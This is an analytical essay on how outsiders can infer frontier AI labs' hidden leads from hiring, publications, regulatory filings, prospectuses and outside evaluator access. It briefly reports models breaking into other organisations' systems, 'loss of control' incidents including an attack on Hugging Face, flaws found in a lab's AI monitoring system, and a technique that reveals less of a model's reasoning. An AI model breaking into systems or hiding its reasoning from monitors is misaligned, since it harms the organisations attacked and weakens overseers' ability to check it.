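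By the time Zoph and Metz left, the company had released only a tool for adapting other developers' models. Losing key staff may have held it back, but researchers may also have left because they expected it to struggle. Meta had reportedly tried to buy the company before recruiting Tulloch. Similarly, Safe Superintelligence co-founder Daniel Gross joined Meta after it tried and failed to buy that start-up.

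A proper test would compare many companies over many years. Li and colleagues did this for companies listed in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia between 2010 and 2022. They gave each company a PageRank score, based on the method Google developed to rank web pages:

PRᵢ = (1 − α)/N + α × Σⱼ PRⱼ × (wⱼᵢ / sⱼ)

N is the number of companies, wⱼᵢ is the number of people who moved from company j to company i, and sⱼ is the number who left company j for any company in the network. Li and colleagues set α at 0.85. A company scores highly if it hires people from other high-scoring companies, so ten hires from those companies can raise its score more than ten from a low-scoring one.

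When a company's score rose by one standard deviation, its value the following year was about 2.3% higher, after accounting for workforce size, assets and some other factors. In a separate comparison, companies whose ranking jumped gained about 10% in value relative to similar companies. The effect on earnings was less clear. Li and colleagues acknowledge that good business prospects could attract both staff and investors, so hiring may not have caused the gains in value.

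The study is weak evidence about frontier laboratories because OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies and market value is a poor measure of technical ability. But it does show that a company's position in the job market can change quickly. In the United States, only 73% of companies in the top tenth by AI score stayed there from one year to the next, compared with 91% in the equivalent ranking for other kinds of workers. A good hiring record from two years ago may therefore be out of date.

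There are too few frontier laboratories to repeat the study properly. If an analyst ranked five of them by hiring and by model quality, the same company would come first in both rankings one time in five by chance alone. Anthropic had the best hiring figures in 2025 and did very well in 2026, but it was acquiring more compute over the same period.

### Why famous names mislead

Journalists report moves by people they have heard of. If the ten companies that Zeki tracks lost around 10% of their researchers and engineers a year, about 3,500 would leave in 20 months. Many of them would not have gone to another frontier laboratory, but the 68 moves in the larger Keenable count are still probably only a few percent of the relevant total. The departure of someone who has just solved a major training problem in secret would not make the news, though that person may be far more valuable than anyone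 on the list.

Fame also reflects past work. Shazeer is best known for a 2017 paper, and Jumper for AlphaFold, which is not a language model. Both may still be exceptional, but outsiders have much better evidence of what they did for Google years ago than of what they would have done there next.

Well-known researchers may also move more often than others. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer scientists and found that publishing at AI conferences predicted moves to top technology companies more strongly than moves to universities. A rival can read a published researcher's work before making her an offer, but it may not know the name of someone whose best work is secret. A count of famous departures therefore probably makes secretive laboratories look more stable than they are.

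Departures also attract more attention than people who stay. Nolan says AlphaFold's team suffered heavy losses, because 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 named authors have left DeepMind since it was published in July 2021. But that means the team lost about 11% of its remaining members a year, while SignalFire's retention rate implies that DeepMind lost about 12% of its recent recruits a year. Long-serving staff usually leave less often than recent recruits, so the team may have lost somewhat more people than expected, but there was no mass departure.

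### How to read a departure

People rarely give a complete account of why they leave a company, partly because they may still own shares in it or want to work with former colleagues again. Weng said that being a co-founder of Thinking Machines was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused role. The Information then reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. Her explanation may be entirely true, but it contains almost no information about Thinking Machines' methods.

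People's reasons for leaving are more useful as evidence when many give them independently. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan about large offers from rivals, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the attraction of shares in companies about to go public. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research laboratory were suddenly expected to build products. Zeki's researchers also suspect that DeepMind's stricter publication rules made it less attractive. If so, a policy meant to keep methods from rivals may have encouraged people who knew those methods to join those rivals.

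Staff frustration with a company's position in the race is better evidence of where it stands than complaints about publishing. Staff who have seen both the released and unreleased models may know that their company is behind. A researcher who leaves because she cannot publish may still think the company's models are excellent.

Timing can also explain a departure. Eligible Anthropic employees could sell or transfer up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. If many leave in the spring of 2027, they may have been waiting to sell shares. Axios also reports that some researchers are moving now because they fear AI will soon automate much of their work and weaken their bargaining position.

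Losing a whole team is usually more serious, because its members can take shared know-how with them. But some clusters of departures happen by chance. If each member of a 20-person team has a 10% chance of leaving in a year, the chance that at least five leave is about 4%. A laboratory with 50 such teams should expect about two of these clusters a year. Five people leaving in the same month for the same employer would be harder to dismiss as chance.

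Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, two more AlphaFold researchers, followed Jumper to Anthropic shortly after he left. The three seem to have moved as a team rather than by coincidence, which could give Anthropic a strong start in AI for biology. Their departures are weaker evidence that Google lost ground in language models. Before they left, DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the AlphaFold paper to other projects, according to the Financial Times, so the original team had largely broken up.

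A company can also lose a team because it has changed strategy. In November 2026 John Langford left Microsoft and said that AI Frontiers, the research group he had led, was over. Microsoft had moved the group into its AI division, whose philosophy Langford described as "scaling, and aggressively not research", according to Mint. Microsoft's website still described the group as part of the AI division, and the company did not respond publicly. Langford's account is evidence that Microsoft was giving up some long-term research, but not that its current models were weak. That same month, Microsoft claimed to have a base model close to one of OpenAI's.

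Where departing researchers go helps show what their old employer has lost. Zeki found that of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over a year, a quarter joined Anthropic, about a fifth joined Meta and one in seven joined OpenAI. These companies have enough chips to use almost anything a DeepMind researcher knows, so each move helps a competitor as well as depriving DeepMind of an employee.

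A researcher who founds a start-up usually has far less compute than a large laboratory. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for his company, Ineffable Intelligence. Rzeczpospolita's *Wielka ucieczka z Big Tech. Start-upy przejmują najlepsze mózgi AI* reports that investors now give some new companies access to thousands of the latest Nvidia chips, and that start-ups are hiring whole research groups from large firms. Thousands of chips are enough to test many new methods, but not to match a laboratory with the equivalent of a million chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, helped to fund Dean's start-up, according to The Week's *Google* (2026), so it may still benefit from his work.

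A researcher's move would reveal most if the new employer had fewer chips, paid less and offered no prospect of a large gain on its shares. Few moves in 2025 and 2026 met these conditions, because Anthropic and OpenAI were expected to go public at enormous valuations. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, and new recruits can hardly expect another fifteenfold rise in a year. If DeepMind's researchers keep joining Anthropic in 2027 anyway, Anthropic's methods or way of working will be a more likely explanation.

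## What papers, citations and author lists reveal, and what silence reveals

Counts of job moves give every researcher the same weight. Publications let analysts select researchers roughly by quality, because reviewers and other scientists have already judged the work. Papers also list their authors and employers, so analysts have long used them to estimate how much of the world's AI talent each country or company has.

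### From conference papers to national shares

The best-known estimate comes from MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, which samples papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* explains that its staff look up each author's degrees and current employer using LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources. They treat the country of an author's first degree as the author's country of origin. To rank institutions, they give each paper one point and split it equally among its authors, so a paper by one author at Tsinghua University and one at Stanford gives each university half a point.

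MacroPolo sampled 175 papers with 675 authors from the 2019 conference, and 186 papers with 867 authors from 2022. The share of authors with a first degree from China rose from 29% to 47%, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The 2022 figure has a margin of error of 7 percentage points. If the 2019 margin was similar, the margin for the change is about 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point rise.

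The share of researchers working in the United States also fell, but their number may not have. The conference accepted 2,671 papers in 2022, up from 1,428 in 2019, and the average paper had more authors. The shares in the table come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The numbers of authors are estimates that apply those shares to the whole conference, and they count someone with two papers twice.

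| Authors working in | Share, 2019 | Share, 2022 | Estimated authors, 2019 | Estimated authors, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59% | 42% | 3,200 | 5,200 |
| China | 11% | 28% | 600 | 3,500 |

American institutions had about 60% more authors in 2022 than in 2019, while Chinese institutions had nearly six times as many.

China's share depends heavily on how selective the sample is. MacroPolo also looked up all 955 researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation in 2022, roughly the top 2% of submissions. *Behind the U.S.-China AI Race* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that 26% had a Chinese first degree and 12% worked in China, figures that appear to be for this group. Both are about half of China's share among all authors. If a few methods matter far more than the rest, the smaller group is probably the better guide to who will find them, though a conference committee's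 choice of talks is a crude way to identify those people.

### Researchers who stayed in the United States

Matt Sheehan, who had worked on the first MacroPolo study, went back to its 2019 sample with Sophie Zhuang for the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank. Of the 675 authors, 100 had a first degree from China and worked or studied at an American institution in 2019. By late 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. American institutions therefore lost a little over 2% of the group a year, despite visa restrictions, the pandemic and several prosecutions of Chinese scientists that later collapsed.

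The sample contains only people who had already come to the United States, so it can't show whether others were still coming. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that 38% of top researchers at American organisations in 2022 had Chinese degrees. Combined with MacroPolo's shares, this implies that about 34% of all authors with Chinese first degrees were in the United States (0.38 × 0.42 / 0.47), down from 56% in 2019. The United States was therefore keeping nearly all the Chinese researchers it had while attracting a smaller proportion of new ones.

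A retention rate is also a poor measure of what a country loses when particular people leave. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, was one of the ten who moved to China. Sheehan and Zhuang count him as 1% of their sample, the same as a doctoral student who stayed.

### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, using OpenAlex, a free database of research publications. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could find, 111 (55%) had been only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been at an American institution at some point, 31 of them for only one year.

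In June 2026 the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 authors, with similar results. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 53.5% had only been at Chinese institutions. Thirty-one people were credited on all of the first five papers, and 31 are credited on all seven, so they appear to be the same people. DeepSeek seems to have kept its core team together for over a year, unless it also credits people who have left.

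These author lists include many people who are not researchers. DeepSeek's V3 report lists 197 authors, and nearly a quarter of them worked only on labelling data (30 people) or on business and compliance (17).

OpenAlex also seems to have confused some authors with other people of the same name. The current employers it lists for DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely to employ someone who recently helped train a language model. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, tested OpenAlex on 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe, and found that its precision was "not high". For example, it linked the name Zhang Zhiguo to three unrelated sets of institutions, probably because the name belonged to three people. The problem also affects other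 databases and non-Chinese names. Harzing, in *The myth of the academic superstar*, found more than 2,000 apparent academics who published at least an article a day, most of whom were several people combined.

Such errors could produce one of the Hoover study's main findings. Authors with American experience averaged about 2,200 citations, twice the average for all DeepSeek authors, and Zegart and Johnston conclude that they were among the most accomplished people on the team. But a profile that combines two people usually lists more employers and more citations than either person's own profile would. Some of the difference may be real, but it's impossible to tell how much from the study.

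The effect on the 55% is harder to predict. Confusing a DeepSeek engineer with an American namesake makes the engineer appear to have spent time in the US, while an engineer who took a master's degree in California without publishing anything there will look as if she never left China. The finding that most of the team trained in China is probably right, because it would take many errors in one direction to overturn it. It is good evidence that a company can approach the frontier with mostly Chinese-trained staff, but we can't tell how many such people China has from one company chosen for its success.

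Zegart and Johnston also argue that many of DeepSeek's central contributors were better established academically than the team behind OpenAI's o1. The 31 core members had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the 265 people credited on o1. However, this compares DeepSeek's core with OpenAI's full list, and DeepSeek's full list had a median of 249.

### What citations measure

The median citation count for DeepSeek's authors had risen to 681 by the 2026 update, partly because other researchers were citing the company's recent papers. Much of DeepSeek's talent therefore showed up in citation counts only after the company had become famous. Anyone trying to identify a similar company before it becomes famous will have only lower counts to go on, like DeepSeek's earlier ones.

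Besides being delayed, citation counts favor work on fashionable topics over equally good work on unfashionable ones. MacroPolo adds that survey papers collect many citations because they are easy to cite, and that groups of authors sometimes cite each other to raise their totals. It chose conference papers partly for these reasons. It also found that China's share of AI research is larger in citation studies that require fewer citations or include very many papers.

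Long author lists make citation totals still harder to interpret. If a paper with 200 authors receives 2,000 citations, the usual method adds 2,000 to every author's record, including the people who labelled data. Dividing the citations equally gives each author ten, which is far too few for whoever had the main idea.

A more basic problem is that companies now choose what to publish partly by how little it would help a rival. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) justified measuring talent through papers on the grounds that leading AI research was "relatively open source". Five years later, when Albergotti asked the chief executive of a major AI company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. A company gets no citations for a method it keeps secret. Google's researchers are famous for the transformer because Google published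 it, but they would have been just as talented if it had not.

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 excellent researchers, and 60% of the first country's researchers publish but only 20% of the second's. In a count of published researchers, the first country will appear to have 75% of the talent. The Economist warned of a bias like this when it applied a similar analysis to NeurIPS 2025. It pointed out that Chinese academics often need top conference papers for promotion, while much of America's best talent works in secretive laboratories.

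Even so, secrecy can't explain most of the shift towards China. China's largest measured gains came between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, before OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4. According to The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race*, 51% of authors in 2025 had started out in China, only four points more than in 2022. Secrecy also affects figures for where people studied less than figures for where they work, because American laboratories employ many Chinese-trained researchers. About half of the people on a leaked staff list for Meta's superintelligence unit were from China.

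Publication counts work better for comparing institutions that all have good reasons to publish. Fore (2025) reported in *Move over Harvard and MIT* that Tsinghua was ahead of the Ivy League universities in AI output. That comparison is reasonable, but the same count would be nearly useless for comparing Tsinghua with Anthropic.

### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

If companies stop publishing their most important work, an observer could look for what has disappeared. The classic case is Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split by themselves. In 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский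 физик Георгий Флёров*.

Flyorov wrote to Igor Kurchatov, his former supervisor, and got no reply. He then wrote to Stalin, warning that the Soviet Union must not abandon its own research. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Flyorov was right about the bomb, but Soviet leaders did not depend on him to learn of it. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that, shortly after the German invasion of June 1941, Soviet intelligence reported British and American work on a fission weapon. Both scientists and spies had urged Stalin to start the small bomb programme he began in late 1942 or early 1943, according to the Wilson Center's *Pervukhin, Mikhail*.

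Flyorov's inference was good because he knew the field well enough to expect papers. Physicists everywhere had been excited about fission, and no failure had since made them lose interest. His own discovery had also drawn no American response, though the bookseller Ptak points out that the Soviet Union's pact with Germany gave Americans another reason to ignore it.

Physicists' other military work could explain a decline in published fission research, but not its complete disappearance. Time's *Science Hush-Hushed* (1942) reported that a meeting of the American Physical Society had only 50 papers instead of the usual 150 or more. If fission papers had declined by the same proportion, about a third would have remained.

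### A similar test for AI

An analyst trying to repeat Flyorov's inference would first need a list of authors who had regularly published on a topic and still worked for the same company. Data on job moves can help identify who stayed, though a researcher may change projects without changing employer. The analyst should also choose the topic before looking for a gap, because among hundreds of topics, some will show one by chance.

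The expected number of papers has to allow for the company's general publication policy. If a group published 12 papers a year on one topic, and the company has since halved its publications on everything else, the group should now publish about six. If papers appear independently, the chance of none in a year is 0.25% (e^−6). For a single researcher who used to publish two papers a year, the expected number is one, and the chance of none is 37%, so one famous author's silence is very weak evidence. Even for groups this size, a search of 400 would find about one that published nothing by chance.

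Even if chance doesn't explain a group's silence, the group may not have found anything. It may have failed, since researchers seldom publish failures, or moved on to building products. Suppose 10% of a company's research topics lead to an important secret method and all of these go quiet, while 30% of the other topics go quiet for ordinary reasons. Then only 27% of the quiet topics involve an important secret method (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.27)). Flyorov could be more confident because he had few ordinary reasons to consider, whereas in AI a strict publication policy is an ordinary reason for silence on almost every topic.

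The evidence would be stronger if universities and other companies were still actively publishing on the same topic, because the idea would then be less likely to have failed. It would be stronger still if the company kept hiring people who worked on it. But a company that expected outsiders to check for this could let the group publish a few minor papers.

With a six-month embargo and the usual delays of peer review, an analyst might need a year to tell whether a lab is keeping a method secret or is just slow to publish it. Rivals released their own reasoning models less than a year after o1-preview, so the test would be most useful for methods that spread slowly, such as ways to make training cheaper.

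### Job advertisements and patents

Job advertisements can appear much earlier than papers, because a company has to recruit people before they can do the work. Several sudden advertisements for specialists in an unusual kind of chip, for instance, could reveal a new project. But advertisements show what a company wants to try, not what it has discovered. They rarely name the team, and one advertisement may lead to no hires or to 20. A company can also staff its most secret projects without advertising, through private approaches or internal transfers.

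Baseline data on demand for AI talent are also poor. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that demand seemed to be growing faster than supply, but added that it could assess demand only to a "limited extent". If a government has trouble measuring demand across the country, an outsider will find it hard to tell whether ten extra job advertisements at one laboratory are unusual.

An analyst could easily count patents by topic and compare companies, because each patent names its inventors, carries a date and describes the invention in detail. But a laboratory with few patents may have few inventions or many that it prefers not to describe. Although a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, a company can hardly tell whether a rival is using its training method inside a private data centre. The application must also explain how the invention works, and it normally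 becomes public 18 months after filing, so secrecy is often the better choice for such a method.

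## What regulators, investors and outside evaluators get to see

A company can keep a training method out of papers and patents, but it has less choice about what it tells regulators. Several laws now require developers of large models to document them or report on their risks. Companies that sell shares to the public must also describe their business to investors, and some laboratories have given outside evaluators access. These groups all learn things that papers and job moves do not reveal, though regulators and evaluators usually have to keep most of it confidential.

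### What the European Union can ask for

The EU's AI Act requires the most disclosure. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required a company that offers a new general-purpose model in the EU to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The documentation must cover the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. It must also cover where the data came from, how the company filtered it, and how many operations the training took. This is nearly everything that OpenAI left out of its report on GPT-4. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

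The public gets much less. The company must publish a summary of its training content using the Commission's template, which requires the web domains that supplied the most material but only broad ranges for amounts. The top range for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek-V3 (14.8 trillion) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (33 trillion) would be reported in the same range. Under Article 78, officials must protect trade secrets, including source code, and request only what they strictly need.

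The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and it sent requests for information that month. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself and demand access to the source code to do so.

Officials with these documents could estimate company effects far better than Mertens and colleagues did, because they would have each company's own compute figure instead of an outsider's guess. If two models scored the same and one had used a third of the other's compute, an official would know that its developer had better methods or data, or had distilled a stronger model, and could check the documentation to find out which.

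The cause of a lead might still be hard to find. A developer could truthfully write that it used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. That describes DeepSeek-R1 but leaves out how to choose the problems or keep the training stable, and the documentation would not record engineers' judgement. The documentation duty also applies only to models on the EU market. A recital to the EU AI Act, which guides how courts read it, excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights are not affected. A laboratory could argue that this exclusion covers an unreleased model that helps its researchers.

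### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some of what the EU rules miss. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those internal risks, normally every three months. Members of the public cannot get these summaries through a records request.

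Such a summary might be the only official notice of a hidden model, but it covers catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as mass casualties or very large damage from things like weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. A model that could break into every major operating system ought to appear in a summary, but a model whose only unusual ability was designing cheaper training runs might not, although it would do more for its owner's lead. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to explain how they train their models. Developers can remove trade secrets from what they publish, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

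Another Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, any use of synthetic data, and whether they cleaned the data. The law makes no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and forced it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law during the case because xAI had argued in general terms and had not shown that its datasets were distinctive.

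A summary this general probably reveals little about the data mixture, which is the most valuable part. Two developers could both list web pages, code and mathematics, even if one used five times as much mathematics as the other. xAI's objection is more reasonable for an unusual source. If a company had found that an obscure archive greatly improved its models, rivals would know where to look once the company named it.

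New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes duties similar to those in SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement. An auditor who checks safety practices may have to look at internal models and records, but has little reason to write down a training recipe.

The table also includes securities law, because Anthropic's share sale has made it an important source of information about a frontier laboratory.

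| Rule | Compute | Methods | Data | Unreleased capabilities | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Training operations and time | Architecture, training methods, design choices | Sources, amount, filtering | Not for purely internal models | Officials, on request and in confidence |
| EU AI Act, training summary | No | No | Main sources, amounts in broad ranges | No | The public |
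| California's SB 53 | No figure, but covered developers have passed 10^26 operations | No | No | Catastrophic risks from internal use | The public sees the framework, and the state sees the summaries |
| California's AB 2013 | No | Broad cleaning steps only | High-level summary | No | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | No | No | Similar to SB 53 | The public sees the framework, and the state sees incident reports |
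| Illinois's SB 315 | No | No | No | Where they bear on the safety practices under audit | Auditors |
| US securities law | Important spending and commitments | Rarely | Rarely | Important risks and incidents | The public |

Only the EU's technical documentation is likely to reveal a hidden method. SB 53 and similar laws are more likely to reveal a hidden dangerous capability. No regulator is entitled to both kinds of information about the same model, because European officials can learn how a company made a model it has released, while Californian officials learn about the risks of unreleased models.

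Enforcement may reveal more than routine reports do. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In a lawsuit, a court can force a company to produce internal records, though it may seal those that contain trade secrets.

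Other governments depend on companies' goodwill. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had worked together before. This model was one of the most likely to show a hidden lead, since outsiders could mostly use only its more restricted twin, Fable 5.1.

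### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors can sue if it contains a material error or omits a required material fact, even if the company did not mean to mislead them. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Anthropic therefore had strong reasons to get its figures right when it filed in October 2026.

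The figures on compute are in dollars. According to Financial Express, Anthropic's amended disclosure put its commitments at about $895.4 billion on 30 September, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 122 times the $7.33 billion that The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* gives for Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. The commitments run for years, so they are better evidence of how much compute Anthropic expects to have than of how much it has now.

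Some contracts are detailed enough for a rough estimate of how many chips they cover. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. At illustrative prices of $3 and $5 per chip per hour, that monthly payment would rent about 1.4 million or 850,000 chips, respectively. Even a rough range is useful for a company that rents nearly all its chips. The deal also shows that one frontier laboratory can supply compute to another, which makes chip ownership an even poorer guide to who can train what.

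Anthropic told investors much less about how it trains its models. It warned that a training run might fail, that runs can take weeks or months, and that they cost "many millions of dollars", which could mean $20 million or $800 million. The total headcount of 5,300 doesn't show how many employees can design a training run or fix one that is failing.

The warnings about theft are equally general. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions hostile states, insiders, job applicants with false identities, and employees under pressure to share data. An investor can conclude that Anthropic has secrets worth stealing, but can't tell what they are or how long they will last. Securities rules also let a company black out information in the contracts it files if that information is not material and the company treats it as private.

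The prospectus reveals more about strategy. According to Zvi, Anthropic's main business plan is to have its models improve their successors, and the company claims it will lose to rivals otherwise. An investor who believes that would want to know how far Anthropic has got. The filing gives a little evidence of what the models can do. It discloses that four of them broke into other organisations' systems during sessions of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. But this disclosure covers only incidents, so it would leave out a model that improved training without harming anyone.

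Going public can also discourage a company from saying more, because the law restricts statements before an offering that could stimulate interest in the shares. When Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft, it cited Rule 135, which permits short notices, and gave little more than the type of shares and that it had not set their number or price. Companies can usually keep releasing the kinds of factual information they already release regularly, but a laboratory that had never published its training loss would find it harder to argue that a first set of figures, like OpenAI's, was routine.

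The risk of shareholder lawsuits can also make a company cautious about disclosure after it goes public. If it publishes a promising internal result and its next model disappoints, shareholders may sue, claiming the result misled them. Saying nothing is usually safer. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that silence alone does not violate the main securities anti-fraud rule, although leaving out facts can be unlawful if it makes another statement misleading.

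Anthropic still made public statements under these restrictions. Zvi noted that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay on slowing AI development, with proposals for legislation, before the company's quiet period ended. Anthropic also voluntarily disclosed some information that was not in its draft prospectus. According to The Indian Express, the draft omitted how much Anthropic spent on safety research, but the company reported in a blog post that safety had received 6% of its compute for AI research and development in a sample week in July. Lawyers may have prevented other disclosures, but outsiders cannot see what was withheld.

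### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can see more than investors and ask questions that aren't on a regulator's form. In September 2026 Amodei called for outside evaluators with the right to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". The White House accord that leading companies signed later that month also included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

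Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports on 5 October because they feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced much more generous terms for METR, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

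OpenAI's terms are narrower. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a summer pilot with METR and Redwood Research. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the agreements OpenAI signed in November with METR and three other organisations. The table compares four of the arrangements. Apollo Research and Transluce, like METR, test models for safety risks.

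| Arrangement | Access | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Six people with company laptops, office space and internal systems | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto over findings, and METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | One person from each, with internal code, documents and some technical staff | Escorts on site, and devices that never left it | A broad summary of a 61-page report, with no right to disclose redactions independently |
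| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and records | Conversations mainly with pre-approved staff | Two reports, which can explain how redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | Six weeks with selected models and safety evaluations | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

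Under Anthropic's terms, METR's staff can use internal systems, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR. So if an unreleased model had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, METR would probably find out and could warn the public about the risk.

METR would be less able to explain a hidden lead in methods. Anthropic told employees not to share model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. If Anthropic's efficiency came from an unusual architecture, METR might see that training was cheap without learning why. The instruction does not mention data mixtures or reinforcement learning tasks, which may matter more. METR could in principle learn about those, but it has no reason to publish the details.

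OpenAI's assessors may see more about methods. OpenAI offers them source code and training data where an assessment needs it, but gives them less freedom to explore. They have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI replied to critics that standards for such work do not yet exist, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

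Evaluators with limited access may not realise what they are missing. When METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they initially had two days at OpenAI, which grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that the researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

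METR and Redwood also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that their wish not to deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But banks cannot choose their examiners or decide which records to show them.

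A report without redactions may still rest on evidence that readers cannot check. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assessed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions and tried to mark where its conclusions depended on information that readers could not see. This helps outsiders tell which conclusions they have to take on trust.

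### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". If the report was right, the technique was valuable to rivals, and it also mattered for safety, because OpenAI's staff monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning.

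Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. According to The Wall Street Journal, its security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. Some of them had used disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

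OpenAI says it fired the researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It also says it had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using the app was not the only reason for the dismissals. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled and never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

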